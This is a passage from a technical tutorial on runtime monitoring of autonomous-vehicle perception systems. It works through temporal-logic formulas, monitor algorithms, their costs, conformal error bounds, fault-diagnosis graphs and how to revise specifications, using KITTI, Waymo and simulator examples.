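A derived requirement is also valid only for the planner it came from, so the supplier contract should state the assumed speed, braking, sight distance, holding time and reaction time. If a software update shortens the holding time from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds, detection at 15 metres per second can begin as late as 0.82 seconds, and a detector the manufacturer had rejected as too slow may become acceptable.

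## Running the check and reading its result

A monitor is a program that evaluates a formula on a trace. An offline monitor runs on a finished recording, while an online monitor runs as the car drives and receives one frame at a time. The two can return verdicts on the same formula at different times. Evaluating the formula can become too slow to be usable when the recording is long or the street is crowded.

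### Filling a table backwards

An offline monitor builds a table with a row for each frame and a column for each part of the formula. It starts with the last frame, because the value of "always" or "until" in one frame depends on its value in the next:

```
(always A) now   = A now and (always A) in the next frame
(A until B) now  = B now or (A now and (A until B) in the next frame)
```

Take the rule that a confidence above 0.7 on track 2 must be followed by one above 0.6 in the next frame:

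```
always (confidence2 > 0.7 implies next confidence2 > 0.6)
```

The monitor fills this table from top to bottom:

| Frame | Confidence | Above 0.7 | Next frame above 0.6 | "Implies" | "Always" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | no | yes (no next frame) | true | true |
| 4 | 0.80 | yes | yes | true | true |
| 3 | 0.59 | no | yes | true | true |
| 2 | 0.65 | no | no | true | true |
| 1 | 0.57 | no | yes | true | true |
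| 0 | 0.75 | yes | no | false | false |

The last cell holds the verdict, which is that track 2 violates the rule. Each row depends only on the row above it, so the monitor can discard older rows and handle a long recording with little memory. To compute robustness, the monitor replaces "and" with the minimum and "or" with the maximum.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues use the same method for STPL, with two additions. When a formula stores a time, their algorithm repeats the backward pass for every frame in which the formula could have stored it. For 200 frames, the algorithm computes 20,100 rows instead of 200. When a formula has object variables, each cell holds one value for every way of assigning objects to the variables, so five objects and three variables give 125 values per cell.

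### The end of the recording

In the table above, "next" is true in frame 5, although there is no frame 6. In the STPL algorithm, however, "next A" is always false in the last frame, and "A until B" has the value of B there. An engineer who wants "next A" to be true in the last frame can write "not next not A" instead.

If the formula has a time limit, the choice affects more than one frame, so the half-second rule for labelled pedestrians should leave out the last half second of a recording. That is about 6 per cent of an 8.8-second clip.

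### Online monitoring and late verdicts

Balakrishnan and colleagues' tool PerceMon keeps the most recent frames in a buffer and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. The buffer is just long enough to cover the formula's look-back and look-ahead. For example, the rule that a new object must persist for two more frames needs the previous frame, the current one and the next two, so the buffer holds four frames. At 25 frames a second, the result for a new object may come 0.08 seconds after the object appears.

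The delay grows with the time limit. If a rule says confidence must stay high for the next second, the monitor cannot confirm a pass until that second is over, and a car moving at 15 metres per second will have travelled 15 metres. The monitor can report a violation sooner, because a single low score breaks the rule. With an "eventually" rule, it can confirm a pass as soon as the condition is met, but it cannot confirm a violation until the deadline. Some monitors therefore report the range of robustness values that are still possible and narrow it as frames arrive.

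Rewriting the formula with past operators often helps. These two versions of the two-threshold rule have the same verdict on a whole recording:

```
always ( confidence2 > 0.7 implies always[0, 0.21 s] confidence2 > 0.6 )
always ( (once[0, 0.21 s] confidence2 > 0.7) implies confidence2 > 0.6 )
```

The upper version attaches the failure to frame 0, where the score was 0.75, and a monitor that waits for the full window reports it in frame 5. The lower version attaches the failure to frame 1, where the score drops to 0.57. This is when the problem occurs, and the monitor needs no later frame to report it.

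Rewriting a requirement as a past formula does not make it possible to find a violation before the deadline. If a detector has half a second to report a pedestrian, it has not broken the rule until that half second has passed, so the check for a detection has to wait until then.

### Computing cost

Monitoring full STPL is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast general method for monitoring it. The difficulty comes from the stored times, which STPL takes from an older logic, Timed Propositional Temporal Logic.

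Hekmatnejad and colleagues avoid the worst case by supporting only a fragment, in which the algorithm can deal with each stored time separately. The running time then grows at most in proportion to:

objects^variables · stored times · formula length · frames² · K · c

Here K is the amount of computation needed for one operation on regions, such as intersecting boxes, and c is the number of frames in the longest time window. For a fixed number of object variables, the expression is polynomial. Each additional variable multiplies the work by the number of objects, so a frame with 20 objects has 400 pairs and 8,000 triples. K also depends on how the program stores regions. A plain list of rectangles can grow exponentially with repeated operations, while a quadtree, which recursively divides the image into quarters, keeps K bounded.

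They measured running times on a laptop, using street scenes from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset with up to 24 objects in a frame.

| Formula | Object variables | 25 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula without stored times or regions | 1 | 0.002 s | 0.008 s |
| Boxes never change, comparing pairs of frames | 2 | 1.25 s | 63.5 s |
| Boxes never change, using "always" and "eventually" on regions | 1 | 0.006 s | 0.18 s |
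| A vanished object needs something that hides it | 3 | 2.23 s | 46.9 s |

The formulas in the two middle rows express the same requirement, but checking one of them on 200 frames is about 360 times faster. The faster formula compares the intersection of all the boxes with their union, so it needs neither a second object variable nor a stored time. When a check is too slow, it is worth looking for an equivalent formula before buying a faster computer.

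In another test, the team ran the formula about vanished objects on 25 frames with an artificial number of objects. It took 0.06 seconds with 5 objects, 0.44 seconds with 10, 2.4 seconds with 20, and 20 seconds with 40. In theory, the time should grow by a factor of 8 each time the number of objects doubles, and the measured factors lie between 5.5 and 8.3.

Running time grows with the square of the number of frames, which is the bigger problem for long drives. At 25 frames a second, an hour of video has 90,000 frames. If the running time of the slowest formula in the table kept growing at the same rate, checking that hour would take about 149 days, whereas checking it as 450 separate clips of 200 frames would take about 8 hours. Cutting the drive into clips is safe for a formula with short time windows, as long as neighbouring clips overlap by the length of the window. Hekmatnejad and colleagues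 also suggest first searching a large dataset with a simpler query language, then running STPL only on the stretches found.

Online monitoring takes less computation because the buffer is short. Balakrishnan's team connected PerceMon to CARLA, a driving simulator, through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes messages between programs. The detector YOLO and the tracker DeepSORT published their results as messages, which the monitor read. The table gives the monitor's average time per frame for the two consistency rules, one on existence in the previous frame and one on overlap.

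| Average number of objects | Existence rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0070 ms | 0.0073 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

At 25 frames a second, each frame allows 40 milliseconds, so the monitor uses less than 2 per cent of the time even with 10 objects. But going from 5 objects to 10 multiplied the time by 39 for one rule and 27 for the other. If each further doubling had a similar effect, 20 objects would take about 20 milliseconds, and 40 objects would take roughly half a second or more. Two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast, but a team that drives in busy streets should measure the time there.

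### From verdicts to a measurement

A test drive produces thousands of verdicts, so a team comparing two versions of a detector needs a summary. The simplest is the share of tracks that violate the formula. On the six KITTI frames, this share takes four different values for the two-threshold rule, depending on how one treats missing detections and tracks on which the rule never applies.

| Missing detections | Share of all tracks | Share of tracks with a score above 0.7 |
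|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Counted as violations | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 |

The right-hand column is the better measure, because track 4 never exceeds 0.7, so its pass is vacuous. A team has to keep to whichever version it picks, and should report the number of tracks as well as the percentage.

The share of violating tracks also depends on how long the tracks are. Suppose each frame has a 1 per cent chance of a dip in confidence, independently of the others. Then 39 per cent of tracks with 50 frames contain a dip, compared with 87 per cent of tracks with 200 frames. A tracker that breaks tracks into short pieces would therefore make the detector appear better.

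Counting violations per hour of driving avoids this. Several bad frames in a row should count as one violation, or a single long failure will dominate the figure. The rate depends on the traffic, so two detectors should be compared on the same recordings. Estimating it also takes a lot of driving, because one violation in the 0.24 seconds of the KITTI example would give a rate of 15,000 an hour. If a detector has no violations in T hours, and violations occur independently, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate is −ln 0.05 / T, or about 3/T. After 100 hours without a violation, the upper limit is therefore about 3 violations per 100 hours.

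The distribution of robustness values contains more information than a pass rate. If the fifth percentile falls from 0.08 to 0.01 after retraining, more tracks are close to failing, even if the pass rate is unchanged. This analysis requires STL or TQTL, because STPL has only true and false. Margins in pixels and confidence need separate distributions.

### Comparing detectors

*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) made the first comparison of this kind, using TQTL to test YOLO and SqueezeDet on driving videos without labels. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where part of the team worked, the most common errors were missed and misclassified objects, and phantom objects were also common. In one case, a detector mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian when the view from behind reduced the tyre to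 a thin vertical line. The school's account does not rank the two detectors.

Four years later, *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions* (Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues, 2023) compared plain YOLO with IA-YOLO, which adjusts each image before detection. A small network chooses the settings of six filters for each image, for example to remove fog or raise contrast. The team cut ten clips, each showing a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, from dashcam videos on YouTube and checked them with PerceMon. Their rule was that after a pedestrian is detected with a confidence of at least 0.3, the confidence for that same pedestrian must stay above 0.25 for the next four frames.

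| Clips | Robustness, plain YOLO | Robustness, IA-YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Fog (4) | −0.25 in all four | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| Night (6) | −0.25 in two, 0.07 to 0.29 in four | 0.18 to 0.58 |

The repeated −0.25 is the value a missing detection would produce if the monitor gave it a confidence of 0. In that case, YOLO lost the pedestrian in at least one frame, but the value does not show for how long. The change of sign in six clips is better evidence for IA-YOLO than the higher positive values, because the same confidence score can mean different things in different models. A clip would also pass if the detector's confidence never reached 0.3, because the rule would not be triggered, and the results do not include how often each detector triggered it. Ten hand-picked clips are also too few to estimate a failure rate.

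Both comparisons use detectors that are now old. *Consensus-Based Temporal-Spatial Metric for Forensic Video Analysis* (Rosasco, Volta et al., 2026) is a newer comparison that covers YOLO11, Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR and RetinaNet. It uses a fixed metric rather than formulas. The metric combines several quantities, including how well the detected time spans overlap with the correct ones, how much their start and end points jitter, and how much computation the detector needs.

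*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) looks for the border between the weather conditions in which a detector meets a task requirement and those in which it does not. A program picks each new weather setting to test based on earlier results. In 183 of 190 trials with three weather factors, it met its error targets for the border and stayed within them, after an average of 69 tests. Choosing settings at random did so in 42 trials. Each border applies only to one detector, one set of scenes and one requirement, and using another detector's border on the same images can reverse the decision. It is still unknown whether borders from these tests hold for natural weather on a new route.

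A border is more useful than an average because it gives the conditions under which the car should slow down or hand over control. An STL formula could serve as the task requirement in such a search.

### When the monitor has to estimate the signal

A monitor has the detector's exact confidence, because the detector outputs it. Requirements derived from the vehicle's needs often concern other quantities, such as the true distance to a pedestrian, which a camera can only estimate. If the requirement is a distance of at least 5 metres and the estimate is 5.3, the robustness of 0.3 guarantees that the requirement is met only if the error is known to be at most 0.3 metres.

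Conformal prediction, the method from the factory study, provides such a limit. It takes one random moment from each of 1,000 held-out drives and calculates the error, which is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true distance. It then sorts the errors, and the 901st smallest is the limit for 90 per cent. The error on a new, similar drive is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so it stays within the limit with a probability of at least 901/1,001. If the limit is 0.4 metres, subtracting it from the estimate gives 4.9 metres, and the monitor can no longer confirm that the car is keeping its distance.

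The argument holds regardless of how the estimator works or how its errors are distributed. However, each error must come from a separate drive, because neighbouring frames of one drive have similar errors.

The obvious way to use this with temporal logic is to train a network to predict the robustness of one formula, and then to calibrate it. Every new formula then needs new training. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, presented a monitor in May 2026 that handles a whole family of formulas after one round of training. Unlike Embedding Temporal Logic, it estimates physical quantities instead of comparing images with reference images. It works as follows:

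1. The engineer chooses predicates and time windows. The team used seven predicates, such as clearance ahead, and five windows that reach back 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps.
2. Combining each predicate and window with "historically" and with "once" gives 7 · 5 · 2 = 70 small formulas.
3. A network learns to predict the robustness of all 70 from the last four images.
4. On held-out drives, the team compares the predictions with the true values. For each drive, it takes the largest overestimate among the 70, after scaling the errors to make them comparable, and finds the conformal limit for these largest errors.
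5. While the system runs, the monitor subtracts the limit, scaled back, from each prediction. This gives 70 lower bounds.
6. For a longer formula, it takes the minimum of the bounds for "and" and the maximum for "or".

Suppose a lane change requires enough clearance ahead and on the left over the last four steps. The predictions are 1.5 and 1.2, and the limit is 1.0 for both. Subtracting the limit gives lower bounds of 0.5 and 0.2. Their minimum is 0.2, so the monitor certifies the manoeuvre as safe. If the prediction on the left were 0.8, the result would be −0.2 and the monitor would report "uncertain", because the true clearance could still be sufficient.

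The last step produces a valid lower bound from the individual lower bounds because raising an input of a minimum or maximum never lowers the result. If all 70 bounds hold, so does every bound computed by combining them, and the 10 per cent risk does not have to be divided among the formulas. Hoxha and colleagues also prove that no smaller set of predictions is enough for combinations of this kind. Each small formula is itself a member of the family, so the monitor must be able to recover its value.

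The family has no "not" operator because negation would turn a lower bound into an upper one. "A implies B" can therefore be written only if one of the original seven predicates expresses the opposite of A. This restricts detector requirements, most of which contain "implies".

### Tests at a crossing and on Waymo data

The team compared this monitor with a simpler one that predicts only the seven current values, stores them in a buffer and applies the time windows itself. The simpler monitor's network has an easier task, but its error limit must cover the worst prediction in the whole window.

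One test used a simulated robot that crosses the paths of three pedestrians, with 1,000 runs for calibration and 500 for testing. The other used real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1,066 scenes for calibration and 567 for testing, each 8.8 seconds long. The rule in the table requires enough clearance ahead throughout the window. It held at almost every moment in both tests, so a perfect monitor would certify about 100 per cent of them.

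| Steps back | Crossing, 70 formulas | Crossing, buffer | Waymo, 70 formulas | Waymo, buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 95.8% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 87.4% | 60.0% | 85.5% | 74.4% |

Predicting the small formulas directly gives a smaller error limit for long windows than the buffer version does. At the crossing, the limit for 16 steps was 0.56, compared with 2.25 for the buffer version. These limits were computed separately for each formula, using stored calibration errors. A single limit for the whole family would be at least as large, so the monitor could certify fewer moments.

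Harder rules gave weaker results. One of the Waymo rules was true 62 per cent of the time, but the monitor certified only 33 per cent of moments. A combination of three safety-critical rules was true 34 per cent of the time, and the monitor certified 2.6 per cent of moments.

Another Waymo rule was true 96 per cent of the time. When it was false, the monitor still certified safety in 31.9 per cent of moments. This is consistent with the guarantee, because these errors make up about 1.3 per cent of all moments, far below the permitted 10 per cent. The guarantee is an average over safe and dangerous moments, so when danger is rare, a monitor can meet it while missing a large part of the danger. Readers of a 90 per cent conformal guarantee therefore also need the error rate for the cases where the rule is false.

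Hoxha and colleagues also tested a stricter guarantee, which gives a 90 per cent probability that all the bounds hold throughout a drive. This eliminated false certifications for every rule, but the share of moments certified for this rule fell from 85 to 52 per cent.

Both guarantees assume that the calibration drives and the new drive are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The team ensured this on the Waymo data by splitting one set of scenes at random. If the calibration drives were sunny and the new drive is foggy, the assumption fails and the limit may be too small. Hoxha and colleagues point to versions of conformal prediction that tolerate a bounded change in conditions but give wider limits.

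The Waymo test also used small bird's-eye views drawn from the vehicles' recorded positions instead of camera images, so it did not include the errors an object detector would make.

### Diagnostic graphs

A violated formula shows that something went wrong, but often not where. In the KITTI frames, several failures came from the tracker, not the detector. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) addresses the problem of locating the fault without using temporal logic.

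Their method starts with a list of possible failures, such as the camera detector missing an obstacle, and a set of tests that each cover a few of them. A test might compare the obstacles detected by the camera with those detected by the lidar. A diagnostic graph links each test to the failures it covers, and an algorithm looks for the smallest set of failures that explains all the test results.

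Suppose a car compares its camera, lidar and radar in pairs, and the camera disagrees with the other two, which agree with each other. The explanation with the fewest faults is that the camera failed. But lidar and radar could also have missed the same obstacle, in which case the camera is right. With three outputs compared this way, the method can identify only one fault with certainty. In general, for N possible failures, the number of faults it can always identify is at most (N − 1)/2, and no more than the number of tests that cover any one failure.

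Real tests also raise false alarms. In the probabilistic version, each possible failure has a probability d that the test detects it when it is present, and a probability a that the test raises a false alarm when it is absent. The probability that the test passes is the product of (1 − d) over the failures that are present and (1 − a) over those that are absent. If d is 0.9, a is 0.02 and one of two possible failures is present, the test passes with probability 0.1 · 0.98, or about 10 per cent. The team learns d and a from labelled data, then computes the most likely failures. It also trained a neural network to do the same job.

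Antonante and colleagues tried the method on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. They ran 18 tests on the outputs of the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that merges them. The possible failures included missed or phantom obstacles, wrong classes and position errors of more than 2.5 metres. Some of their algorithms identified faults more accurately than common alternatives, and in realistic scenarios the warning came early enough to stop the car before an accident. The computation typically took less than 5 milliseconds.

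To account for time, the team also joined the graphs of several moments and added tests across them, such as one requiring that an obstacle not disappear while it is in view. This improved the results slightly. They also prove that joining identical graphs never reduces the number of faults the method can identify.

The two approaches can be combined, because a test in the graph can be any check that passes or fails. One test could be an STL formula about disappearing pedestrians, and another could compare camera and lidar output. If the formula fails but the camera and lidar show the pedestrian in the same place, the fault is probably in the tracker.

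## Revising a specification after a failure

When a recording violates a formula, the fault can lie in the detector, the tracker, a label or the formula itself. A team should establish the cause before changing anything. If it is in a hurry, it will be tempted to blame the formula, because editing a formula takes a minute and retraining a detector can take weeks.

### Sorting violations by cause

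| Cause | What the recording shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | One object's class, score or existence changes without a visible reason | The detector or its training data |
| Tracker | A number jumps to a box with a different position or size | The tracker, or the way the formula matches objects |
| Label | The detector's output fits the image, but the ground truth does not | The label |
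| Formula | The output is good enough for the vehicle, but the formula is false | The formula, or the script that computes its signals |

A wrong label can cause a violation only if the formula uses ground truth. Labels are worth checking in that case, because 17 of KITTI's 21 tracking sequences have inconsistent occlusion labels. To test the tracker, an engineer can correct the identity numbers by hand and run the formula again. If the violation remains, the tracker is at most part of the cause.

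### A limit on falling confidence

Requirement 4 in the STPL paper makes a good exercise. It forbids an object's confidence from falling by more than 10 per cent within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops below 10 per second during the first of those seconds. With two abbreviations, the formula is:

```
fall = eventually exists B: ( B = A and τ − x ≤ 2
           and confidence(B) < 0.9 · confidence(A) )
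slow = next eventually ( (F − x) / (τ − x) < 10 and τ − x ≤ 1 )

always for all A@x: ( fall implies slow )
```

At 25 frames a second, "slow" is never true in the KITTI recording, so every fall of more than 10 per cent is a violation. These violations occur only in track 2.

| Frame | Confidence | 90 per cent of it | Lowest later confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.57 | violated |
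| 1 | 0.57 | 0.513 | 0.59 | holds |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.585 | 0.59 | holds |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.531 | 0.62 | holds |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.62 | violated |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.558 | none | holds |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention only the violation in frame 0. As with the two-threshold rule, the detector is responsible for that violation, and the cyclist's score never gets back to 0.675.

The violation in frame 4 remains after the tracker's identity switch is corrected. The switch led to a comparison between scores of 0.80 and 0.62, which belong to two different people. The pedestrian's own score falls from 0.80 to 0.68, a drop of 15 per cent, which also breaks the rule. The correction also reveals that the cyclist has no detection in frame 4. That gap does not violate this formula, because a missing detection has no score to compare.

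The formula has a fault of its own, which the six frames don't trigger. If the next frame arrives 0.12 seconds after frame x instead of 0.04, the frame rate since frame x is 8.3 per second, and that single delay is enough to excuse any fall in the next two seconds. But if the camera stalls for 1.5 seconds, when the exception is needed most, it doesn't apply, because there is no frame within the first second for "slow" to use.

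### Checking only new objects

Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider the formula too strict because it applies the limit to every object in every frame. Their revision applies it only to objects that were absent from the previous frame:

```
always for all A@x: (
    (previously for all C: C ≠ A) implies (fall implies slow) )
```

The cyclist is new in frame 0, so the fall from 0.75 to 0.57 still violates the formula. Number 2 is not new in frame 4, so the formula is no longer violated there, even though the pedestrian's score really does fall by 15 per cent. Better tracking would not restore the violation, because with correct numbers the pedestrian is new in frame 3 with a score of 0.72, and 0.68 is more than 90 per cent of 0.72.

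The paper's example has the same weakness. A car has scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64 in three frames. These scores violate the original formula because they fall 29 per cent from the second frame to the third. They satisfy the revised formula, which compares 0.64 only with the first score, 0.7. Many objects start with a low score because they are far away. An object that starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.9 could then drop to 0.36 without violating the revised formula. The revised formula also stops checking an object two seconds after it appears.

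In the six frames, 15 detections have a later score under the same number, so the original formula has 15 checks that could fail, while the revised one has four. If the aim is to tolerate a noisy frame, a better revision would keep all 15 checks but fail only when a low score lasts for two frames. The cyclist would still fail because its scores of 0.57 and 0.65 are both below 0.675.

### The cyclist rule of 2018

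The first published revision of this kind came with TQTL. Arizona State University describes a car following a cyclist, where the car needs the right class in order to choose the right model of the cyclist's motion. The requirement was the two-threshold rule for cyclists, including the ban on a change of class:

```
always x. for all A@x: (
    (class(A, x) = cyclist and confidence(A, x) > 0.7) implies
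    always y. ( (x ≤ y and y ≤ x + 5) implies
        (class(A, y) = cyclist and confidence(A, y) > 0.6) ) )
```

The team ran SqueezeDet on a KITTI recording, matched the objects across frames by hand and evaluated the formula. The result was negative because the detector reported no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. In both frames, it had reported a pedestrian at the cyclist's position.

The team then asked what the rest of the car could cope with. If the motion predictor can tolerate an object that changes from cyclist to pedestrian and back, the specification should allow it. The revised version replaces the last line:

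```
        (class(A, y) = cyclist and confidence(A, y) > 0.6)
        or exists B@y: ( class(B, y) = pedestrian
            and distance(A at x, B at y) < 40
            and confidence(B, y) > 0.6 ) ) )
```

Under the revised specification, a pedestrian also counts if its box is centred within 40 pixels of the cyclist's old centre. The recording satisfies this version. The summary on the project poster, *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, omits the pedestrian's minimum confidence, so a rule implemented from that summary would be weaker.

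The relaxed specification no longer constrains the cyclist's class, which is acceptable only if the assumption about the motion predictor holds. That assumption was false for the Uber car in Tempe, whose software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed.

It also makes it less certain that the detector has found the cyclist at all, because any nearby pedestrian can satisfy the rule. The six-frame recording shows how this can happen. The cyclist triggers the rule in frame 0 with a score of 0.75, and the table covers the next five frames. Distances are measured from the centre of the cyclist's box in frame 0.

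| Frame | Number 2 | Original rule | Nearest pedestrian above 0.6 | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyclist, 0.57 | fails | 341 pixels, another person | fails |
| 2 | pedestrian, 0.65 | fails | 37 pixels, the cyclist misclassified | holds |
| 3 | cyclist, 0.59 | fails | 18 pixels, another person | holds |
| 4 | pedestrian, 0.80 | fails | 23 pixels, another person | holds |
| 5 | cyclist, 0.62 | holds | not needed | holds |

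The relaxed rule accepts three more frames, but only frame 2 contains the error it was meant to allow. In frame 4, the detector has lost the cyclist, and the rule holds because another person is standing there.

A fixed radius in pixels is also looser for distant objects. With a focal length of 720 pixels, 40 pixels correspond to about 0.6 metres at a distance of 10 metres and 3.3 metres at 60 metres, which is enough room for several people. A tighter version could require the pedestrian's box to be about as wide as the cyclist's was. The cyclist's box is 211 pixels wide in frame 0, and the misclassified box in frame 2 is 213 pixels wide. The other person's boxes in frames 3 and 4 are 108 and 107 pixels wide, so this condition would accept frame 2 and reject frames 3 and 4.

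### Five ways to change a formula

Most revisions use one of five moves, each of which has a typical cost.

**Narrowing the condition** limits a rule to cases where the detector can reasonably succeed. Track 4 breaks a confidence floor because the car in frame 3 scores 0.58. A pedestrian in front of the car covers 73 per cent of its box, so the engineer may decide to exempt objects that are mostly hidden. The signal "hidden4" is true when a nearer detection covers more than half of the car's box.

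```
before:  always ( detected4 implies confidence4 > 0.6 )
after:   always ( (detected4 and not hidden4) implies confidence4 > 0.6 )
```

The robustness rises from −0.02 to 0.04. The second value comes from frame 0, where the rule still applies, so the pass is not vacuous. But no rule now covers hidden objects, which include people stepping out from behind parked cars. DaRePC, the algorithm for refining perception contracts, makes this kind of change automatically when it removes environments with large errors.

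**Allowing an alternative** adds an "or", as in the cyclist rule. For track 2 and neighbouring frames, a simple case is:

```
before:  always[0, 0.18 s] ( cyclist2 implies
             always[0, 0.05 s] cyclist2 )
after:   always[0, 0.18 s] ( cyclist2 implies
             always[0, 0.05 s] (cyclist2 or pedestrian2) )
```

The track violates the upper formula in frames 1 and 3 and satisfies the lower one. The lower formula would still reject a change from cyclist to car, but it also accepts the change in frame 4, which was an identity switch.

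**Allowing brief lapses** suits software that can bridge a short gap. This version requires a good score in at least one of every two successive frames:

```
before:  always confidence2 > 0.6
after:   always[0, 0.18 s] eventually[0, 0.05 s] confidence2 > 0.6
```

The robustness on track 2 rises from −0.03 to 0.05. However, a detector can fail in every other frame indefinitely and still satisfy the new formula, and a planner that needs three good frames in a row would never react to the object. A counting rule such as "4 of 5 frames" is stricter.

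**Changing a number** repairs the same failure with less effort:

```
before:  always confidence2 > 0.6
after:   always confidence2 > 0.55
```

With the new formula, the robustness is 0.02. If the planner ignores detections below 0.6, detections that the car will not use can satisfy this formula. A new threshold should be justified by something other than the failed recording, such as a change in the planner.

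**Adding a rule** is the right response when a recording shows an obvious failure yet every formula passes. For example, Track 5 satisfies a confidence floor because its only score is 0.76, but the pedestrian then disappears from the image with nothing in front of them.

```
before:  always ( detected5 implies confidence5 > 0.6 )
after:   always ( detected5 implies confidence5 > 0.6 )
         and always[0, 0.18 s] ( detected5 implies
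             always[0, 0.05 s] (detected5 or covered5) )
```

The new formula is false, as it should be. Engineers hear about false alarms through complaints, but they have to search for false passes, for example by watching recordings of near misses that raised no alarm.

The first four moves, with the number lowered, only weaken a formula, so every recording that passed before will still pass. The only verdicts worth reviewing are those that change from false to true, and this formula finds them in an archive:

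```
new and not old
```

After adding a rule, the formula to run is "old and not new", which finds recordings that satisfy the old specification but violate the new one. If the archive contains 300 such recordings and the engineer had one in mind, the revision is probably too broad.

### Fitting numbers and mining formulas

Software can help to choose the numbers. In parametric STL, symbols replace the numbers in a formula, and a program looks for values that fit recorded traces. For track 1, a possible pattern is:

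```
eventually[0, w] confidence1 > c
```

c can be anything below 0.89 if w is 0.09 seconds, or anything below 0.92 if w is 0.13 seconds. The recording does not show which pair the vehicle needs.

With only good recordings, the program can describe how the detector usually behaves, but it needs bad ones to determine what to exclude. Suppose the lowest confidence was 0.66, 0.71 and 0.74 in three good drives, and 0.49 and 0.57 in two bad ones. Any floor from 0.57 up to just below 0.66 separates the two groups, and a program designed to maximize the margin picks the middle, about 0.615.

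Specification mining extends this to the formula's structure. Some methods fill in the numbers in a template supplied by the engineer, and others search for the whole formula. Grammar-based methods lie in between, since the engineer decides which signals and operators the formula may use.

Measured values are uncertain, and a formula that separates the recorded good traces from the bad ones may fail when the values shift slightly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Baharisangari, Gaglione and colleagues (2021) replace each value with an interval. Their program looks for a formula that every trace within the good traces' intervals satisfies and every trace within the bad traces' intervals violates, and it maximises the worst-case robustness. In their experiments, this method was up to 10,000 times faster than drawing many sample traces from the intervals and learning from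 those.

They also prove that perfect separation is possible if, for every pair of a good trace and a bad one, some quantity has intervals that do not overlap at some moment. For example, with an uncertainty of 0.05, scores of 0.66 and 0.57 give the intervals 0.61 to 0.71 and 0.52 to 0.62, which overlap, so these scores are not enough to separate the traces. When no moment separates the traces, the program returns the formula with the best worst case.

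The theorem guarantees that a separating formula exists, but not that it makes sense. With enough "or" operators, a formula can just list the peculiarities of each good recording. Baharisangari and colleagues therefore limit the size of the formula, which makes such memorising harder.

### Learned monitors that predict failures

Mined formulas can also warn of trouble ahead. A vehicle's safety rule often concerns something that the vehicle cannot measure exactly, such as the true distance to an obstacle. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, learn STL formulas that predict a violation of such a rule from signals the vehicle does have. The method works as follows:

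1. A simulator runs the vehicle many times, and the true safety rule labels each run as safe or unsafe.
2. The program cuts the last 100 simulation steps from each run, so that the formula has to predict the outcome early.
3. It starts with a random formula from the engineer's grammar, repeatedly replaces parts of it and fits the numbers. At first it often accepts changes that make the formula worse, which helps it to escape dead ends, and later it rarely does.
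4. It repeats this on ten batches of 200 runs and gets ten formulas.
5. To judge a new run, it adds up the ten robustness values and predicts "unsafe" unless the sum is positive.

Unsafe runs were rare, at about 15 per cent in one test and 5 per cent in the other. A formula that never raises an alarm then has a low error rate, so the team designed a cost that punishes it. The cost has one part for safe runs and one for unsafe runs, each with the form:

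cost = share misjudged + ½ · average size of their robustness + 2 if the share exceeds 0.7

A formula that misses every unsafe run costs at least 3, however few such runs there are.

In one test, a car had to stay between 5 and 15 metres behind another car, and dark objects beside the road could mislead its camera system. In the other, a car with a neural network detector had to change lanes before it touched a traffic cone. Each test used 400 new runs.

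| Method | Following: accuracy | Following: unsafe runs caught | Cones: accuracy | Cones: unsafe runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten formulas, summed robustness | 95% | 77% | 93% | 96% |
| Voting decision trees | 83% | 0% | 94% | 4% |
| STL by enumeration | 80% | 3% | 94% | 4% |
| STL by decision tree | 83% | 0% | 94% | 0% |

The method in the last row returned the formula "true", which every run satisfies. It flagged no failures, yet its accuracy on the cones was higher than the new method's. A team that revises a rule by hand to reduce its error rate can also end up with a rule that flags no failures.

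The new method caught 53 of the 69 unsafe runs in the following test, so it could supplement other safety measures but not replace them. The test also included only one verdict per run, 100 steps before the run ended. A car on the road would need a verdict at every step, which would create many more chances for false alarms.

The learned formulas are short enough to read, and reading them is worthwhile. One from the following test is:

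```
eventually[321, end] always black_pixels < 37.6
```

Nesterini and colleagues interpret one mined formula, which uses "eventually always", as a rule against getting too close to a black object. This fits the task, but on a finite recording "eventually always" depends only on the last frame, where "always" is easiest to satisfy. The formula therefore checks a single image in any run of at least 321 steps. Another formula, from the cone test, includes the condition that the orange pixel count is below zero, which is impossible. An engineer should simplify a mined formula and test it on a few invented traces before adding it to a specification.

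### Keeping the rule and retraining the system

If the formula did not cause the failure, the system should change rather than the rule. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure with two roles. A regulator writes STL rules and evaluates recorded runs without seeing inside the system. A designer then receives the results and retrains the system.

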